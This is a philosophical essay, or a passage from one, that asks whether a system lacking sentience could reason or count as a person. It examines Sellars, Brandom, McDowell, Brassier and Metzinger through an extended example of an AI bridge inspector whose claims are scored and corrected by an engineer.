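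An engineer who treats a colleague as a person has thoughts such as "We shall not certify a bridge that we haven't checked." Having this thought is different from assigning the colleague to a natural kind. She could examine his body for years without finding his membership in that "we." This is why Sellars says we should join the language of persons to the scientific image and need not reconcile the two.

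deVries (2012), in *Ontology and the Completeness of Sellars’s Two Images*, objects that "joining" suggests a scientific image that could first exist on its own. Scientists design experiments, draw inferences and blame each other for misconduct, so anyone who has a scientific image already has the language of persons. If he is right, an engineer who describes a robot purely as circuitry is still relying on that language, though this doesn't tell her whether to apply it to the robot.

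### Could a robot that feels nothing belong?

Much of what Sellars says supports the view that a robot could have normative commitments. He treats intentions as a kind of thought and defines thoughts by their roles. An important part of the role of "shall" is its tie to action. Klemick reports that, for Sellars, a child hasn't mastered the word until announcing "Now I shall raise my hand" tends to make the child's hand go up. This requirement doesn't refer to what raising a hand feels like. Suppose the bridge inspector has a state that works like "We shall keep people off unsafe bridges", infers from it that it should recommend closing a bridge, and does so. It is hard to say what the inspector is missing, because membership in the "we" is not a further natural property that it could lack. deVries also reads Sellars's concepts of personhood as functional, so they don't commit anyone to a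 view about what persons are ultimately made of.

The case against the robot starts from perception. Sellars thinks human perceptual knowledge depends on sensations, although a sensation is not itself knowledge. Without sensations, he argues, nobody could explain how there even seem to be coloured objects. He also says that sensation and thought are so closely related in perception that, if sensations turned out to be something over and above the physical, we would have to "take back" the claim that thoughts are brain processes. Thoughts and brain processes would each resemble speech and run in parallel, but they would be different things. A robot built to match the brain process might then have something that merely resembles thinking.

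This would seriously weaken the case for the robot, but it depends on a dualism that Sellars hopes to avoid. His other point, about how things seem coloured, explains something about human perceivers but doesn't show that every perceiver must have sensations. He grants that one can define brain states that resemble and differ from one another much as sensations do, and a robot's camera could presumably have such states too. These states might lead the robot to say "red" at the right times and to withdraw the word when it learned that the lighting was odd. The robot would have no experience of things looking red, so there would be no such experience to explain.

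Sellars leaves open whether a sufficiently complex robot would lack sensations and, if it did, whether it would fail to think. To avoid dualism, he speculates that particles may not be fundamental, and that in a deeper physics sensory qualities might be a dimension of natural processes that occurs only in connection with very complex physical systems, such as the central nervous system. He does not say whether a machine could be such a system. The examples of the dolphin and the Martian don't help much, since a reader naturally supposes that both can feel.

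### Is membership only a courtesy?

Even if recognising a person means adopting an intention towards them, a community can't admit anything it likes, because Sellars's definition requires members to think of themselves as members. Villagers might grow so fond of an old stone bridge that they included it when they said "we", but the bridge would not meet this requirement. Sellars adds in a footnote that nobody really shares a community intention, however often they rehearse it, unless it shows up in their own private intentions where relevant. An inspection system that prints "We shall keep people safe" and then clears every lorry therefore does not share the intention. Nor can other people supply the missing intention for it. deVries points out that others can attribute to me the intention to put something right, but they can't express it for me.

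A community can't withhold membership at will either. Klemick notes that for Sellars a person can have a "we" intention even if nobody else shares it, and that Sellars sees no reason to exclude any rational subject from the moral community. A chess club may turn down an applicant because it has enough members, but villagers who refuse to treat a stranger as someone who can make and keep promises, when she plainly can, are mistaken about her.

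Personhood still depends partly on other people. According to deVries, a state counts as a thought or an action only if some possible interpreter could interpret it as one, and persons exist because certain complex systems interpret themselves and one another. People can't make something a person just by choosing to interpret it as one, since an interpretation can fail, as it does with the stone bridge. But more than one interpretation may succeed with a robot. An engineer can explain why it turned away from the pond by its wiring alone, or by its resolution to stay out of water.

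Somebody wired in the resolution, but that can't decide between these, because parents also train their children's first intentions into them. It matters more whether the robot can criticise its resolutions. Sellars's robot of 1960 applies them and never asks whether they are good. The bridge inspector withdraws a claim about a crack when an engineer corrects it, which is a start. To share the community's intentions, it would also have to be open to correction about its conduct. If someone objected that closing the bridge would cut a village off from the hospital, it would have to weigh this against the danger of a collapse, and either change its recommendation or explain why the objector was mistaken.

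## Brandom's account of commitment without feeling

The bridge inspector couldn't weigh the villagers' access to a hospital against the danger of a collapse without grasping what each is a reason for. Brandom thinks that having concepts consists in abilities of this kind. He adopts Sellars's view that words get their meaning from their place in reasoning, and adds an account of how speakers keep track of one another's claims.

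### Labels and descriptions

Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, starts with the weakest sense in which something can classify its surroundings. A piece of iron sorts environments into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others, but nobody would call this thinking. The British empiricists held that a response counts as thought only if it is a sensation, but Brandom thinks sensation is not what distinguishes thought from a mere response like rusting.

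For Brandom, a label becomes a description when something follows from applying it. He imagines a wand with a light that comes on whenever it points at something "grivey". Someone using it learns that cats and doorknobs are grivey and that dogs and microphones are not. This person could have plenty of sensations and always apply the word correctly, yet still have no idea what they had found out about the cat. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are just as uninformative until someone explains that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means decide later.

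Brandom's parrot squawks "That's red" at red things, but it has no concept of red because it doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that something red all over can't also be green all over. A thermostat that switches the heating on at fifteen degrees has no concept of cold for the same reason, since it can't conclude that the pipes may freeze. In an essay on Sellars, Brandom says that for Sellars's purposes it makes no essential cognitive difference whether a mere responder is an artefact or a sentient animal. Training the parrot to squawk only at things both red and round wouldn't give it a concept either, because it would only have mastered a compound label.

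If the parrot is reliable, its squawk is evidence that something red is nearby, just as a photocell's signal would be. But when John says that the traffic light is red, his listeners can also use what he said as a premise to conclude that cars should stop, and they can hold him responsible for the claim. Brandom traces this idea of responsibility to Kant. On the reading in Brandom (2016), *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, Kant distinguished creatures with minds by what they are responsible for, whereas Descartes had distinguished them by the special stuff they contained.

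Neither the parrot nor the thermostat makes inferences, so we can't use them to judge a system that makes inferences without feeling anything. To judge such a system, Brandom needs a positive account of what a speaker has to do.

### Keeping score on the bridge inspector

Brandom treats conversation as a game in which the players keep score on one another by tracking which claims each speaker is committed to and which of those commitments the speaker is entitled to. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. People who contradict themselves are committed to two incompatible claims but can't be entitled to both.

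In *between saying and doing*, an interview with Marshall, Brandom says that one claim can be a reason for another by committing a speaker to it or by entitling a speaker to it. "The bridge is unsafe" commits a speaker to "A loaded lorry can't safely cross it." "The crack has more than doubled in length" may entitle a speaker to say that the bridge is unsafe, but someone could accept the claim about the crack and wait for a load test before deciding whether the bridge is unsafe.

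Attributing a commitment involves more than predicting what someone will say. Jaakko Reinikainen explains that the scorekeeper also treats the speaker as obliged to uphold the claim if its truth or the speaker's entitlement to it is questioned, and as committed to whatever the scorekeeper thinks follows from it. Two scorekeepers can therefore attribute different commitments to the same speaker. If the engineer knows that ambulances use the bridge, she will treat the inspector as committed to the claim that the ambulance route is unsafe, even if it has never heard of the route. In Brandom's own example, anyone who says that a coin is copper is committed to its melting at about 1,085 °C, whether or not they know this.

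The engineer's score sheet for the inspector might look like this:

| What happens | What the inspector is committed to | Its entitlement to "The bridge is unsafe" | What its commitments rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports that the bridge is unsafe | The bridge is unsafe; a loaded lorry can't safely cross | Granted for now | "The bridge is fit for traffic" |
| It gives its reason | The same, and also that the crack has grown from 4 cm to 10 cm | Depends on the two measurements | The same, and also "The crack has hardly changed" |
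| The engineer says that the last survey used inches | No change | Suspended until it answers her | No change |
| It checks the survey and withdraws its claim | The crack was about 10 cm long at the last survey and still is | None, and it no longer needs any | "The crack has more than doubled" |

At the first stage, nobody has asked for evidence. Brandom holds that scorekeepers normally grant entitlement until they have a reason to withhold it, since a speaker who had to defend every claim in advance could never start. Entitlement also passes from one speaker to another by testimony, so if the authority closes the road and a haulier complains, the authority can refer the complaint to the inspector.

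The engineer's challenge commits her to a claim of her own, that the survey used inches, and she has to produce the survey if someone asks. She has not said that the bridge is safe. While the inspector checks, it is still committed to its claim, so it should not wave a lorry through. But it can't use the claim to support anything else until it has dealt with her point.

Four inches is slightly over ten centimetres, so the inspector withdraws its claim that the crack has grown and the conclusion it drew from that claim. The authority then loses its reason for closing the road. But the inspector is still not entitled to say that the bridge is safe, because a ten-centimetre crack may be dangerous even if it has stopped growing. The engineer can also reasonably trust the inspector less the next time it compares its measurements with an old survey.

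To fill in the sheet, she needs the inspector's statements, the old survey and some knowledge of steel. She doesn't need to know what it was like for the inspector to examine the photographs. The same would be true of a human inspector, since a frightened inspector and a bored one who gave the same evidence would get the same score. This supports Brandom but doesn't settle the matter, because a score can omit a condition that every player has to meet, just as the written record of a chess game omits that the players were awake.

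### Can observation do without experience?

The inspector reported the ten-centimetre measurement in response to a crack, not as an inference from anything else it had said. On Brandom's account, an observation report requires a reliable disposition to respond to things of the right kind, and the response must have a place in reasoning. The parrot meets only the first requirement. If a human observer also experiences the crack, that experience matters only as one of the causes of the report.

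McDowell thinks this leaves out something essential. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, explains the worry behind McDowell's *Mind and World*. Suppose the crack merely causes someone to say "ten centimetres", as a blow to the head might. The crack then explains the statement but gives the speaker no reason for it. The speaker's reasons would all be further statements, and only the effort to avoid contradiction would constrain their thinking, so it would be hard to see how any of it was about the bridge. The opposite mistake, the Myth of the Given, is to suppose that a bare sensation can justify a belief.

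McDowell responds that experience already involves concepts. Someone who sees that a cat is on the mat uses the same conceptual abilities as someone who judges that it is, but involuntarily. What they see can therefore be a reason for what they judge.

Brandom replies to *Mind and World* in *No Experience Necessary* (2000). He argues that reliable responses are already open to rational criticism, because assessing an observer's reliability is one way to assess whether the observer is entitled to a belief. The engineer can photograph a crack of known length and check the inspector's figure against it. If the figure is wrong whenever the lens is wet, she can reject the inspector's reports on rainy days. The crack then bears on what the inspector ought to say, and the inspector's words are about the crack because of the rules for using them.

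This reply seems to answer the charge that the inspector's thinking would be cut off from the world, but it is less convincing about whether the reasons are the inspector's own. If only the engineer knows that the camera is reliable, she has a reason to trust the report, and the inspector may have none. Brandom accepts this much "externalism", the view that a belief can have adequate support that the believer doesn't know about. McDowell rejects it as unnecessary, arguing that experience gives observers grounds of their own.

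When the knowledge of an X first pops into the head of Block's superblindsighter, only the experimenter can say why anyone should trust it, whereas someone who sees an X can say "I can see it." But after a hundred successful trials, the superblindsighter can cite their own record, and an inspector that knows when its measurements are good can do the same. For McDowell this would presumably be a poor substitute for seeing the crack, but it is still a reason that the speaker has.

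McDowell's argument also isn't about feeling as such. He denies that dogs have "experience" in his sense because they lack the conceptual abilities it involves. But Tumulty quotes him as saying he "would not dream of suggesting" that a dog does not see objects, and he doesn't deny that animals are perceptually sensitive. A dog that feels pain still lacks these conceptual abilities, just as the parrot does. McDowell's argument therefore doesn't support the claim that the inspector can't observe cracks because it feels nothing.

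Sachs also worries that Brandom comes close to discarding sentience altogether. He proposes that sentient animals have a bodily, non-rational way of being directed at things, distinct from the way that depends on language. A respondent in the online symposium Syndicate objects that Sachs has misread Brandom, who treats reliable responsive dispositions as essential to concepts like red. These dispositions may connect concepts to the world, but they do little to give sentience a role, since a photocell has them too.

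### The first scorekeeper

The engineer is the one keeping score. If the inspector is committed only because she treats it as committed, she seems to need a thought about the inspector, and on Brandom's account thoughts get their content from the same kind of scorekeeping. So someone must be keeping score on her too. Either this goes on forever, or it ends with a scorekeeper whose thoughts don't get their content from anyone else's scorekeeping. A critic could then say that this scorekeeper must have an ordinary conscious mind, and that the inspector's commitments derive from that mind.

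Part of Brandom's answer is that two people can keep score on each other's commitments, so neither has to come first and no third person has to judge them. They can also treat someone as committed in practice before they think about commitments or have a word for them, for instance by refusing to rely on a neighbour who keeps going back on what he said.

But practice alone can't be enough, because if whatever a group did counted as correct, nobody in the group could keep score badly. Brandom therefore says that scorekeeping is itself subject to norms, and that a speaker's real commitments depend on how others ought to score the speaker. In his system, norms rest on further norms. Simonelli (2020) says in *The Normative/Agentive Correspondence* that Brandom understands the moves in the game of giving and asking for reasons entirely in normative terms.

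Critics raise two objections to Brandom's account of scorekeepers' attitudes. If he describes these attitudes without normative words, he seems to be left with patterns of behaviour, and an indefinite number of rules will fit any pattern so far. If he uses normative words, he seems to assume what he set out to explain. Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, makes the first objection, arguing that one can translate talk of these attitudes into talk of dispositions, so Brandom never separates norms from regularities. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, defends a reading that avoids both objections, but has to correct Brandom's general description of his project to do so.

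The copper coin example shows how hard the problem is. People used copper for thousands of years before anyone could measure its melting point. If a Bronze Age trader who called an ingot copper was already committed to its melting at 1,085 °C, no scorekeeper of the time could have recorded that commitment. It would have to depend on how a better-informed scorekeeper ought to score the trader. Brandom can say this, but then his account depends heavily on what scorekeepers ought to do, and less on the attitudes of actual people than it first suggests.

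Brandom's reply is best read as a refusal to derive norms from anything else. It stops the regress, since nobody needs a special original thought to start the practice, but it doesn't explain how norms arose in a world that had none. Sellars's account of training and natural selection has a similar gap. Neither gap shows that consciousness is what's missing. A critic who says that it is must explain how a feeling could determine which of many rules someone is following, given that a feeling of certainty can accompany the wrong rule as easily as the right one.

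To be a player, the inspector must also keep score on the engineer. A pawn has a status in chess because the players treat it as having one, but it doesn't play chess. If only the engineer kept score, the inspector would be like the pawn. In the story, the inspector starts to keep score on her when it treats her remark about inches as a claim that might be true and checks it. If she had misread the survey, it should have told her so and stood by its report.

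### Animals and people who cannot give reasons

Brandom's requirement that speakers keep score excludes many creatures. When Frápolli and Wischin (2019), in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*, asked him whether research on apes could blur the division between sapience and sentience, he called the division "a sharp, bright line". He accepts, after long discussions with the psychologist Michael Tomasello, that some primates follow norms and treat one another's behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate. But to keep score, a speaker has to distinguish commitment from entitlement and follow how each passes from claim to claim and from speaker to speaker. Brandom sees no evidence that chimpanzees do this, and says Tomasello agreed.

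Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, argues that the social practices of some animals already involve commitments. His main example is the pant grunt, a call by which a chimpanzee signals submission to one of higher rank. By grunting or failing to grunt, the lower-ranking chimpanzee takes a stand on its own rank. Other chimpanzees can infer from this how it will behave and hold it responsible if it behaves otherwise. Nelson thinks these are the two features that led Brandom to reserve commitment for assertions.

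The example makes a good case for something like commitment, but it is less clear where entitlement comes in. A chimpanzee that stops grunting to the dominant male may have to fight him, and winning would secure its new rank, but the fight doesn't look like a reason the chimpanzee offers for having claimed that rank. Brandom could agree with Nelson that the chimpanzee has made a commitment and still say that nobody in the group asks it for reasons. That would be awkward for him, though, because being bound by one's signals would then come earlier, and more gradually, than his bright line allows.

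Nelson also has evidence from crows and amazon parrots, which can do relational matching-to-sample tasks. In these tasks, an animal sees a pair of items and has to choose another pair related in the same way. After two identical circles, for example, it should pick two identical squares over a square and a triangle. Nelson concludes that the birds have the concepts of same and different, because the matching pairs need not share a shape or colour that the birds could simply label. Brandom would still ask what the parrot takes to follow from two things being the same, but the answer is less obvious than it was for the bird that squawked at red things.

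If Nelson is right, commitment doesn't require language. This doesn't make feeling necessary, but it changes the comparison with the bridge inspector, because the first commitments would belong to animals that have something to fear from a rival. Someone might suspect that the fear helped make the grunt binding.

People with severe cognitive impairments raise a more uncomfortable problem. Tumulty points out that philosophers who tie the mind to language usually discuss animals and infants, but rarely people who never become competent speakers. She focuses on McDowell, whose account applies easily only to people who make some reasonable judgments. She argues that he cannot include others on the grounds that they share in human social life, though it may seem that he can. She names Brandom among the philosophers whose views appear to require a similar revision of how we ordinarily think of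 impaired people.

Brandom can say that someone who can't give reasons may still feel pain and joy, and that nothing in his account makes their suffering matter less. That is true, but it answers only part of the objection. By the standard he takes from Kant, a being that is responsible for no judgments or actions does not count as having a mind. A woman who recognises her brother, is pleased when he visits and refuses to eat when he leaves plainly has one, even if she never learns to make a claim. It would be better to treat the score sheet as an account of commitment alone. The account would then imply that she has made no assertions to answer for, which may well be correct, but leave open what else her mind contains.

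### What Brandom says about computers

Brandom was asked about neural networks in a July 2018 interview with Frápolli and Wischin. He rejects the argument, which he attributes to John Searle, that artificial intelligence without sentience is unintelligible, because he denies its assumption that sapience presupposes sentience. He sees no reason in principle why electronic computers could not use concepts. In the preface to his 2018 lectures, he takes computers to be non-sentient because they are not alive, but still treats artificial sapience in them as a prospect with its own challenges.

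Brandom distinguishes a computer that joins human practices, using words people have already made meaningful, from a group of computers that give meaning to their own messages. The group would do this through how its members deal with one another, without help from people. He thinks the second case is much more challenging but that neither is impossible in principle. The bridge inspector needs only the first, since it says "unsafe" in the engineer's language. Children also begin with words that other people have made meaningful.

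Brandom worries about a feature of everyday reasoning that logicians call non-monotonicity, where adding a premise can turn a good inference into a bad one. A red apple of a certain variety is ripe, but a red blackberry is not. If a crack in a girder has grown, one can infer that the girder is weaker, unless somebody has bolted a steel plate over the crack. If the bolts have rusted through, the inference is good again. No one can check every such possibility in advance, so a reasoner has to ignore nearly all of them until one becomes relevant. Brandom calls building this ability into a machine the biggest technical challenge.

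In the earlier interview with Marshall, he describes a project of finding simple abilities that a system without language could have and combining them by fixed steps into the ability to speak, as long division can be built from multiplication and subtraction. He says there are reasons to be sceptical that this will work. He also recommends scorekeeping to people who work on artificial intelligence, and mentions that one version of the computer game *The Sims* used it. A game character can evidently track who owes what to whom without owing anyone anything, so keeping score is not enough to give a program commitments of its own.

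In 2018, Brandom was undecided about neural networks. He thought that they might turn out to handle non-monotonic reasoning well, or that it might be the wrong kind of problem for them. Conversational language models, which often revise a conclusion when a user supplies a new fact, came into wide use later. *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) uses Brandom's theory to argue that an AI system belongs in the space of reasons if it can take part in the game of giving and asking for reasons.

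Even in 2018 Brandom called computers "second-class members of our discursive community", because people use them to extend their senses and treat them as reporters. This fits badly with his sharp line between members and non-members. A strain gauge also extends the senses, but he can't mean that it is slightly committed to what it shows. If he means only that computers are useful to speakers, then they are not members at all. If he means that they have some but not all of a speaker's abilities, then membership comes in degrees, and he would have to consider whether chimpanzees and people with impaired reasoning have some of those abilities too.

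## Brassier's argument that reason can survive the loss of the self

Keeping score on other speakers means treating them as people who answer for what they say. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubts that anyone could keep doing this after learning to think of human beings, themselves included, purely as objects of science. Such people, he writes, "cannot recognize themselves as persons anymore". Brassier (2011), in *The View from Nowhere*, replies that science may well take away the self but leaves the ability to reason. This account of Brassier's paper relies on quotations in De Vos (2017), *Neuroscience and the Conditions of Critique*, which quotes both sides of the exchange.

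### What only a participant can see

Habermas thinks that relationships between people form the human mind, and that one can understand such a mind "only from the perspective of participants". Suppose an engineer closes a bridge and her manager asks why. She could answer that she had slept badly and had read about a collapse the night before. This may be what caused her decision, and a neuroscientist could add much more detail, but the manager still wouldn't know whether the bridge ought to be closed. To find out, he has to ask about the crack in the bridge and judge her answer, which makes him a participant in an argument with her and no longer just an observer.

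Habermas adds that even an observer who claims an absolute viewpoint is still observing as a subject within a community. The neuroscientist, for instance, must defend her description of the engineer's brain to her colleagues, so she depends on the same practice of giving reasons.

Brassier agrees that there is "a constitutive link between subjectivity and rationality", and like Sellars he doesn't expect causes to replace reasons. But he denies that this link prevents science from explaining subjectivity. A biologist can explain how eyes work without making anyone blind, and Brassier thinks neuroscience can likewise explain how a first-person point of view arises in the brain without destroying anyone's ability to reason.

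### Metzinger's self-model

Brassier turns to Thomas Metzinger for the explanation. In *Being No One*, a lecture that shares its title with his main book, Metzinger (2004) argues that the brain simulates a self to manage perception and action. This self-model represents the organism as a whole, including where its limbs are, what it feels and what it is doing. The model can be wrong. In the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described in 1998, a person watches an experimenter brush a rubber hand. The experimenter brushes the person's own hand, hidden behind a screen, at the same moments. Many people soon feel the touch on the rubber hand and say the hand seems to be their own.

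People in the rubber-hand illusion know that the hand is rubber, but knowing this doesn't stop the illusion. Metzinger calls a representation "transparent" when the system that has it can't recognise it as a representation. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a process is transparent when people can see how it works. In Metzinger's sense, the system sees only what is represented, as if through a clean window. Introspection can't reach the earlier steps by which the brain built the representation. An engineer looking at a girder therefore experiences the girder and can't experience it as a model. In the same way, she experiences being someone and can't experience this as a model of an organism. Metzinger concludes that no one has ever had a self.

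In *The Problem With Metzinger*, Graham Harman objects that Metzinger's argument against the self merely repeats the familiar move of reducing individual things to what they are made of or to their effects. The same move would presumably eliminate bridges, which are made of girders and carry traffic. If Harman is right, a more complicated kind of self might survive the argument. This would make Brassier's position less startling but wouldn't refute it, since he only needs a system to be able to reason without experiencing itself as a self.

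Metzinger also considers what would happen if the self-model became "opaque", meaning that the system recognised it as a model it had built. A lucid dream gives some idea of this, because the dreamer still sees a street while knowing that their own mind produced it. A system whose self-model was always opaque would represent itself without taking itself to be a self. Metzinger calls such a system nemocentric, from the Latin for "nobody". It would still organise its activity around itself, for example by planning a route from where its body stood and looking after that body.

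Accepting Metzinger's theory doesn't make anyone nemocentric, just as measuring the lines in an optical illusion doesn't make the illusion disappear. Lindblom (2016) similarly argues that philosophers remain experiencing subjects, however thoroughly they reject the authority of experience in theory. The nemocentric system is so far only a hypothesis, and De Vos notes that neither Metzinger nor Brassier explains how it would avoid an infinite regress. If the system recognises each of its representations as a representation, that recognition is a further representation, which it must also recognise, and so on. The problem seems soluble if the system only has to be able to check any representation when there is a reason to. But then most of its states would be unchecked at any given moment, and it is unclear whether its self-model would be opaque enough for it to count as nemocentric.

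### A subject that is not a self

Against Habermas, Brassier argues that a nemocentric subject, one without the impression of being a self, could occupy the view from nowhere. Once neuroscience had found the neural basis of every representational state, this subject could think of its own judgements as events in nature. It would still be an "empirically situated and biologically embodied locus" for a completely objective view.

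The argument about reason behind this has three premises:

1. Only a subject can reason.
2. To be a subject is to be able to follow rules and revise them for reasons, whereas to be a self is to experience oneself as someone.
3. A system could follow rules and revise them for reasons without experiencing itself as someone.

It follows that a subject without a self could reason. The first premise comes from Brassier's remark about the link between subjectivity and rationality. The other two are only implicit in the passages that De Vos quotes, but Brassier comes close to stating them in "Unfree Improvisation/Compulsive Freedom", a short text he wrote for an event in Glasgow in 2013. He needs the third premise as well as the second because two things can be different and still inseparable, as a tree's shadow is different from the tree but disappears when the tree is cut down.

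The 2013 text is about freedom in musical improvisation. Roden's *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* explains that Brassier places free acts within the ordinary course of causes and rejects the common view that a self produces them without being caused to. On Brassier's account, an act is free if the system that produces it follows rules, can represent those rules, and can change them in ways that affect what it does later. He describes autonomy as "the destitution of selfhood and the subjectivation of the rule". In passages quoted in *Compulsive Freedom* (2015), he calls the improviser's self "the greatest obstacle to the emergence of the act" and compares the improviser to a covert operative working for mechanisms.

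A pianist whose hands always go to the same closing phrase might notice the habit and then avoid or distort the phrase. On Brassier's account, the act is free because the pianist notices the habit and changes it, and no inner owner has to approve. The bridge inspector would also fit this description if, after its mistake over inches, it changed its own procedure to check the units of every old survey.

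Roden doubts that improvisers are following rules. The notes B and F belong both to the chord G7, which leads listeners to expect C, and to the chord D flat 7, so jazz players learn to substitute one chord for the other. Roden regards this as a technique for shaping what listeners expect. A player who ignores it may surprise the audience but hasn't broken a commitment. Roden seems to be right about jazz, but this mainly shows that Brassier chose an awkward example. An engineer who calls a bridge unsafe and then waves a lorry across it has violated a norm, whatever her audience expected.

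Roden objects more generally that Brassier can't explain how rules arise from natural regularities without an interpreter who reads the behaviour as rule-following. This would reintroduce the self only if the interpreter had to be one, and a second nemocentric system could presumably do the interpreting. Brassier still faces Brandom's difficulty about the first scorekeeper, which arises whether or not scorekeepers have selves.

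### Losing the self without losing experience

Brassier writes that acknowledging a rule "requires no appeal to the awareness of a conscious self". Taken literally, this means only that one can explain how a system acknowledges a rule without mentioning a conscious self. Reasoning might still require consciousness, as long as the experience required needn't be the experience of being a self.

Metzinger defines a nemocentric model, as quoted in Klee (2017), *Science-Art*, as one that meets a sufficiently rich set of the conditions for conscious experience but would "not be accompanied by the phenomenal experience of being someone". A nemocentric system is therefore conscious by definition. It might have a pain with a definite location and intensity that did not seem to be happening to anybody. Some meditators report episodes of roughly this kind.

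A zombie, by contrast, would presumably have an ordinary self-model and would insist that it was someone. Even if Brassier has shown that a nemocentric system could reason, it doesn't follow that a zombie or the bridge inspector could.

Metzinger's definition of conscious experience does not by itself close this gap. De Vos quotes Metzinger as saying that conscious experience consists in activating "a coherent and transparent world model within a window of presence". De Vos also describes the system without a self as one whose representations are fully opaque. If all its representations are opaque, it has no transparent world model and so, by Metzinger's definition, no conscious experience. But such a system couldn't be nemocentric in the sense that Klee quotes. The simplest way to make Metzinger consistent is to suppose that only the self-model becomes opaque and the rest of the model stays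 transparent. A wholly opaque system would be a better candidate for a reasoner that feels nothing, but Brassier would still have to show that it could reason.

### The premise Brassier still needs

To conclude that a system without experience could reason, Brassier would have to add that nothing in following and revising rules depends on experience. Some of what he takes from Sellars points this way. "Transcendental Logic and True Representings" extends to minds what Sellars says about knowledge: to call a creature minded is to recognise it as able to take part in giving and asking for reasons. "Concepts and Objects" says that meaning arises from meaningless mechanisms, some in the brain and some in society. Neither statement mentions experience. The second essay also reinstates the distinction between sapience and sentience, in a passage quoted by Streetlight, a contributor to an online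 philosophy forum.

But distinguishing sapience from sentience doesn't show that a creature could have sapience without sentience. Brassier himself, like Sellars, thinks human knowledge depends on sense impressions, which help guide what people see and report.

Brassier may be able to separate the way sensation guides thought from the way it feels. He uses Sellars's robot to explain how states without concepts can guide thought. The robot's tape causally connects its sentences to its surroundings, roughly as sense impressions do for people. If this connection is all that concepts need from sensation, a tape might provide it as well as a feeling does.

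Brassier doesn't draw this conclusion. He uses the robot to explain picturing, and he insists that picturing is not meaning. He describes meaning by referring to "the pattern-conforming behavior of language-using animals", a phrase Lindblom quotes, and animals generally feel things. He also explicitly sets aside the question of whether thinking has to be embodied in physical behaviour.

Peter Wolfendale, a British philosopher whose views are close to Brassier's, goes further. *Arguing No One* (rsbakker, 2014), a blog post by the novelist R. Scott Bakker, quotes Wolfendale's aim of integrating Metzinger's account of phenomenal consciousness into a broadly Sellarsian theory of "rational consciousness". According to Klee, Wolfendale holds that reason is "an abstract protocol", independent of experience and implemented by human language and technology. Wolfendale's example is weight. An animal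 that wants the grubs under a rock can judge by feel whether it could move the rock, but this ability evolved in the earth's gravity and is only reliable there. The concept of mass, which physicists define by its relation to force and acceleration, applies anywhere.

This is a good reason to deny that people can only think about what they could experience. But the physicists who developed the concept of mass were all conscious, and Wolfendale would need a separate argument to show that a thinker who had never felt anything could grasp the concept.

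Brandom states the missing premise when he denies that sapience presupposes sentience, and Brassier could adopt it. But if Brandom is right, the bridge inspector can reason whether or not people have selves, so Metzinger's discovery adds nothing to the case that something can reason without feeling anything.

### Was there a self to lose?

Critics also dispute the more modest conclusion that reasoning doesn't require a self. Bakker (2015), in *Reason, Bondage, Discipline Bakker on Brassier*, describes Brassier as trying to rescue subjectivity from the neurobiological dismantling of the self. He thinks Brassier's defence of norms depends on "metacognitive neglect", roughly, people's failure to notice how little they can observe of their own thinking. If brains mislead people about selves, they may also mislead them about reasons.

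Brassier's answer, as Roden reports it, is that replacing a naive picture of human beings with a scientific one corrects an error, and that the idea of correcting errors depends on the idea of a rational agent. A neuroscientist who tells her colleagues that there are no selves is giving them reasons to change their minds. She can still do this after giving up the self, but not after giving up reasons. The answer seems right as far as it goes, though some philosophers would have her give up beliefs as well. Brassier also describes the agent as "self-conscious". To do without a self, he has to mean only that the agent can keep track of its own judgements and correct them, and Kantians will say that this is too little.

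De Vos complains that the self Metzinger explains away is a straw man. Metzinger starts from a supposedly everyday experience of being someone. De Vos, who draws on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, thinks modern people's basic experience is closer to the opposite, because they feel divided and distant from themselves. He says science has taught them to look at their lives from outside, so that nobody can cook a meal or raise a child without some idea of what the experts say. He thinks people already occupy the view from nowhere, and that Brassier is wrong to look for it in the workings of the brain. He adds that terms such as "agency" and "self-regulation" come from particular psychological theories, not from biology.

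If De Vos is right about how modern people experience themselves, then they already reason without feeling like solid selves, and Brassier's conclusion is true of them. The objection does more damage to Brassier's use of neuroscience, since a brain scan alone can't show what agency is. De Vos's history is hard to believe, though. He says the notion of an everyday experience of being a self emerged only with modern science, but Buddhist philosophers were arguing against belief in a self some two thousand years earlier, which they would have had little reason to do if nobody held it.

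### Persons without selves

Many of those philosophers denied that there are selves but went on talking about persons. In a well-known Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nagasena tells King Milinda that "Nagasena" is only a name, and that no self can be found among his bones, feelings and thoughts. The king has arrived in a chariot, so Nagasena asks him whether the chariot is the axle, the wheels or something apart from them. It is none of these, but "chariot" is still a proper word for the parts when they are put together. The tradition calls chariots and persons conventionally real, even if only their parts are ultimately real. *the need for subjectivity* (2020) compares conventional and ultimate truth with Sellars's manifest and scientific images.

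Mark Siderits defends a modern version of this view in *Personal Identity and Buddhist Philosophy* (2003). He holds that a human life is ultimately a series of physical and mental events that cause one another, and that no self owns them. But it is useful for people to think of this series as a person. Someone who regards next year's toothache as their own will go to the dentist now, so there will be less pain.

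Jay Garfield, in *Losing Ourselves* (2022), argues that nearly everyone believes in a self, whatever theory they officially hold. People can wish for a moment that they had Usain Bolt's body or Stephen Hawking's mind. To make sense of such a wish, they have to imagine themselves as something that owns a body and a mind and could exchange either. Garfield thinks that no such thing exists but that persons do, and he compares persons to roles that human organisms take on in a social world. He doesn't consider persons less real for being conventional, since on his reading of Buddhism nothing is real in any deeper way. *the need for subjectivity* also refuses to treat the picture without subjects as ultimate, and criticises the Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa for doing so.

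Garfield and Siderits support Brassier's claim that a person can do without a self, but neither defends a reasoner that feels nothing. Buddhist philosophy begins with suffering, and the events that make up a person's life include feelings. Garfield and Siderits therefore don't supply the premise about experience that Brassier's argument lacks.

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani draws on Sellars, Brandom and Hegel to reach a related view. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he argues that a mind is what it does, and that it can do this only with others in a shared language. He imagines building an artificial agent in stages. An agent that could track and remember objects would not yet have a mind in the full sense. To get one, it would have to grow up among speakers, somewhat as a child does, and learn to hold its claims to common standards. Roden groups Negarestani with Brassier because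 both regard all reasons as artificial, as moves in language games.

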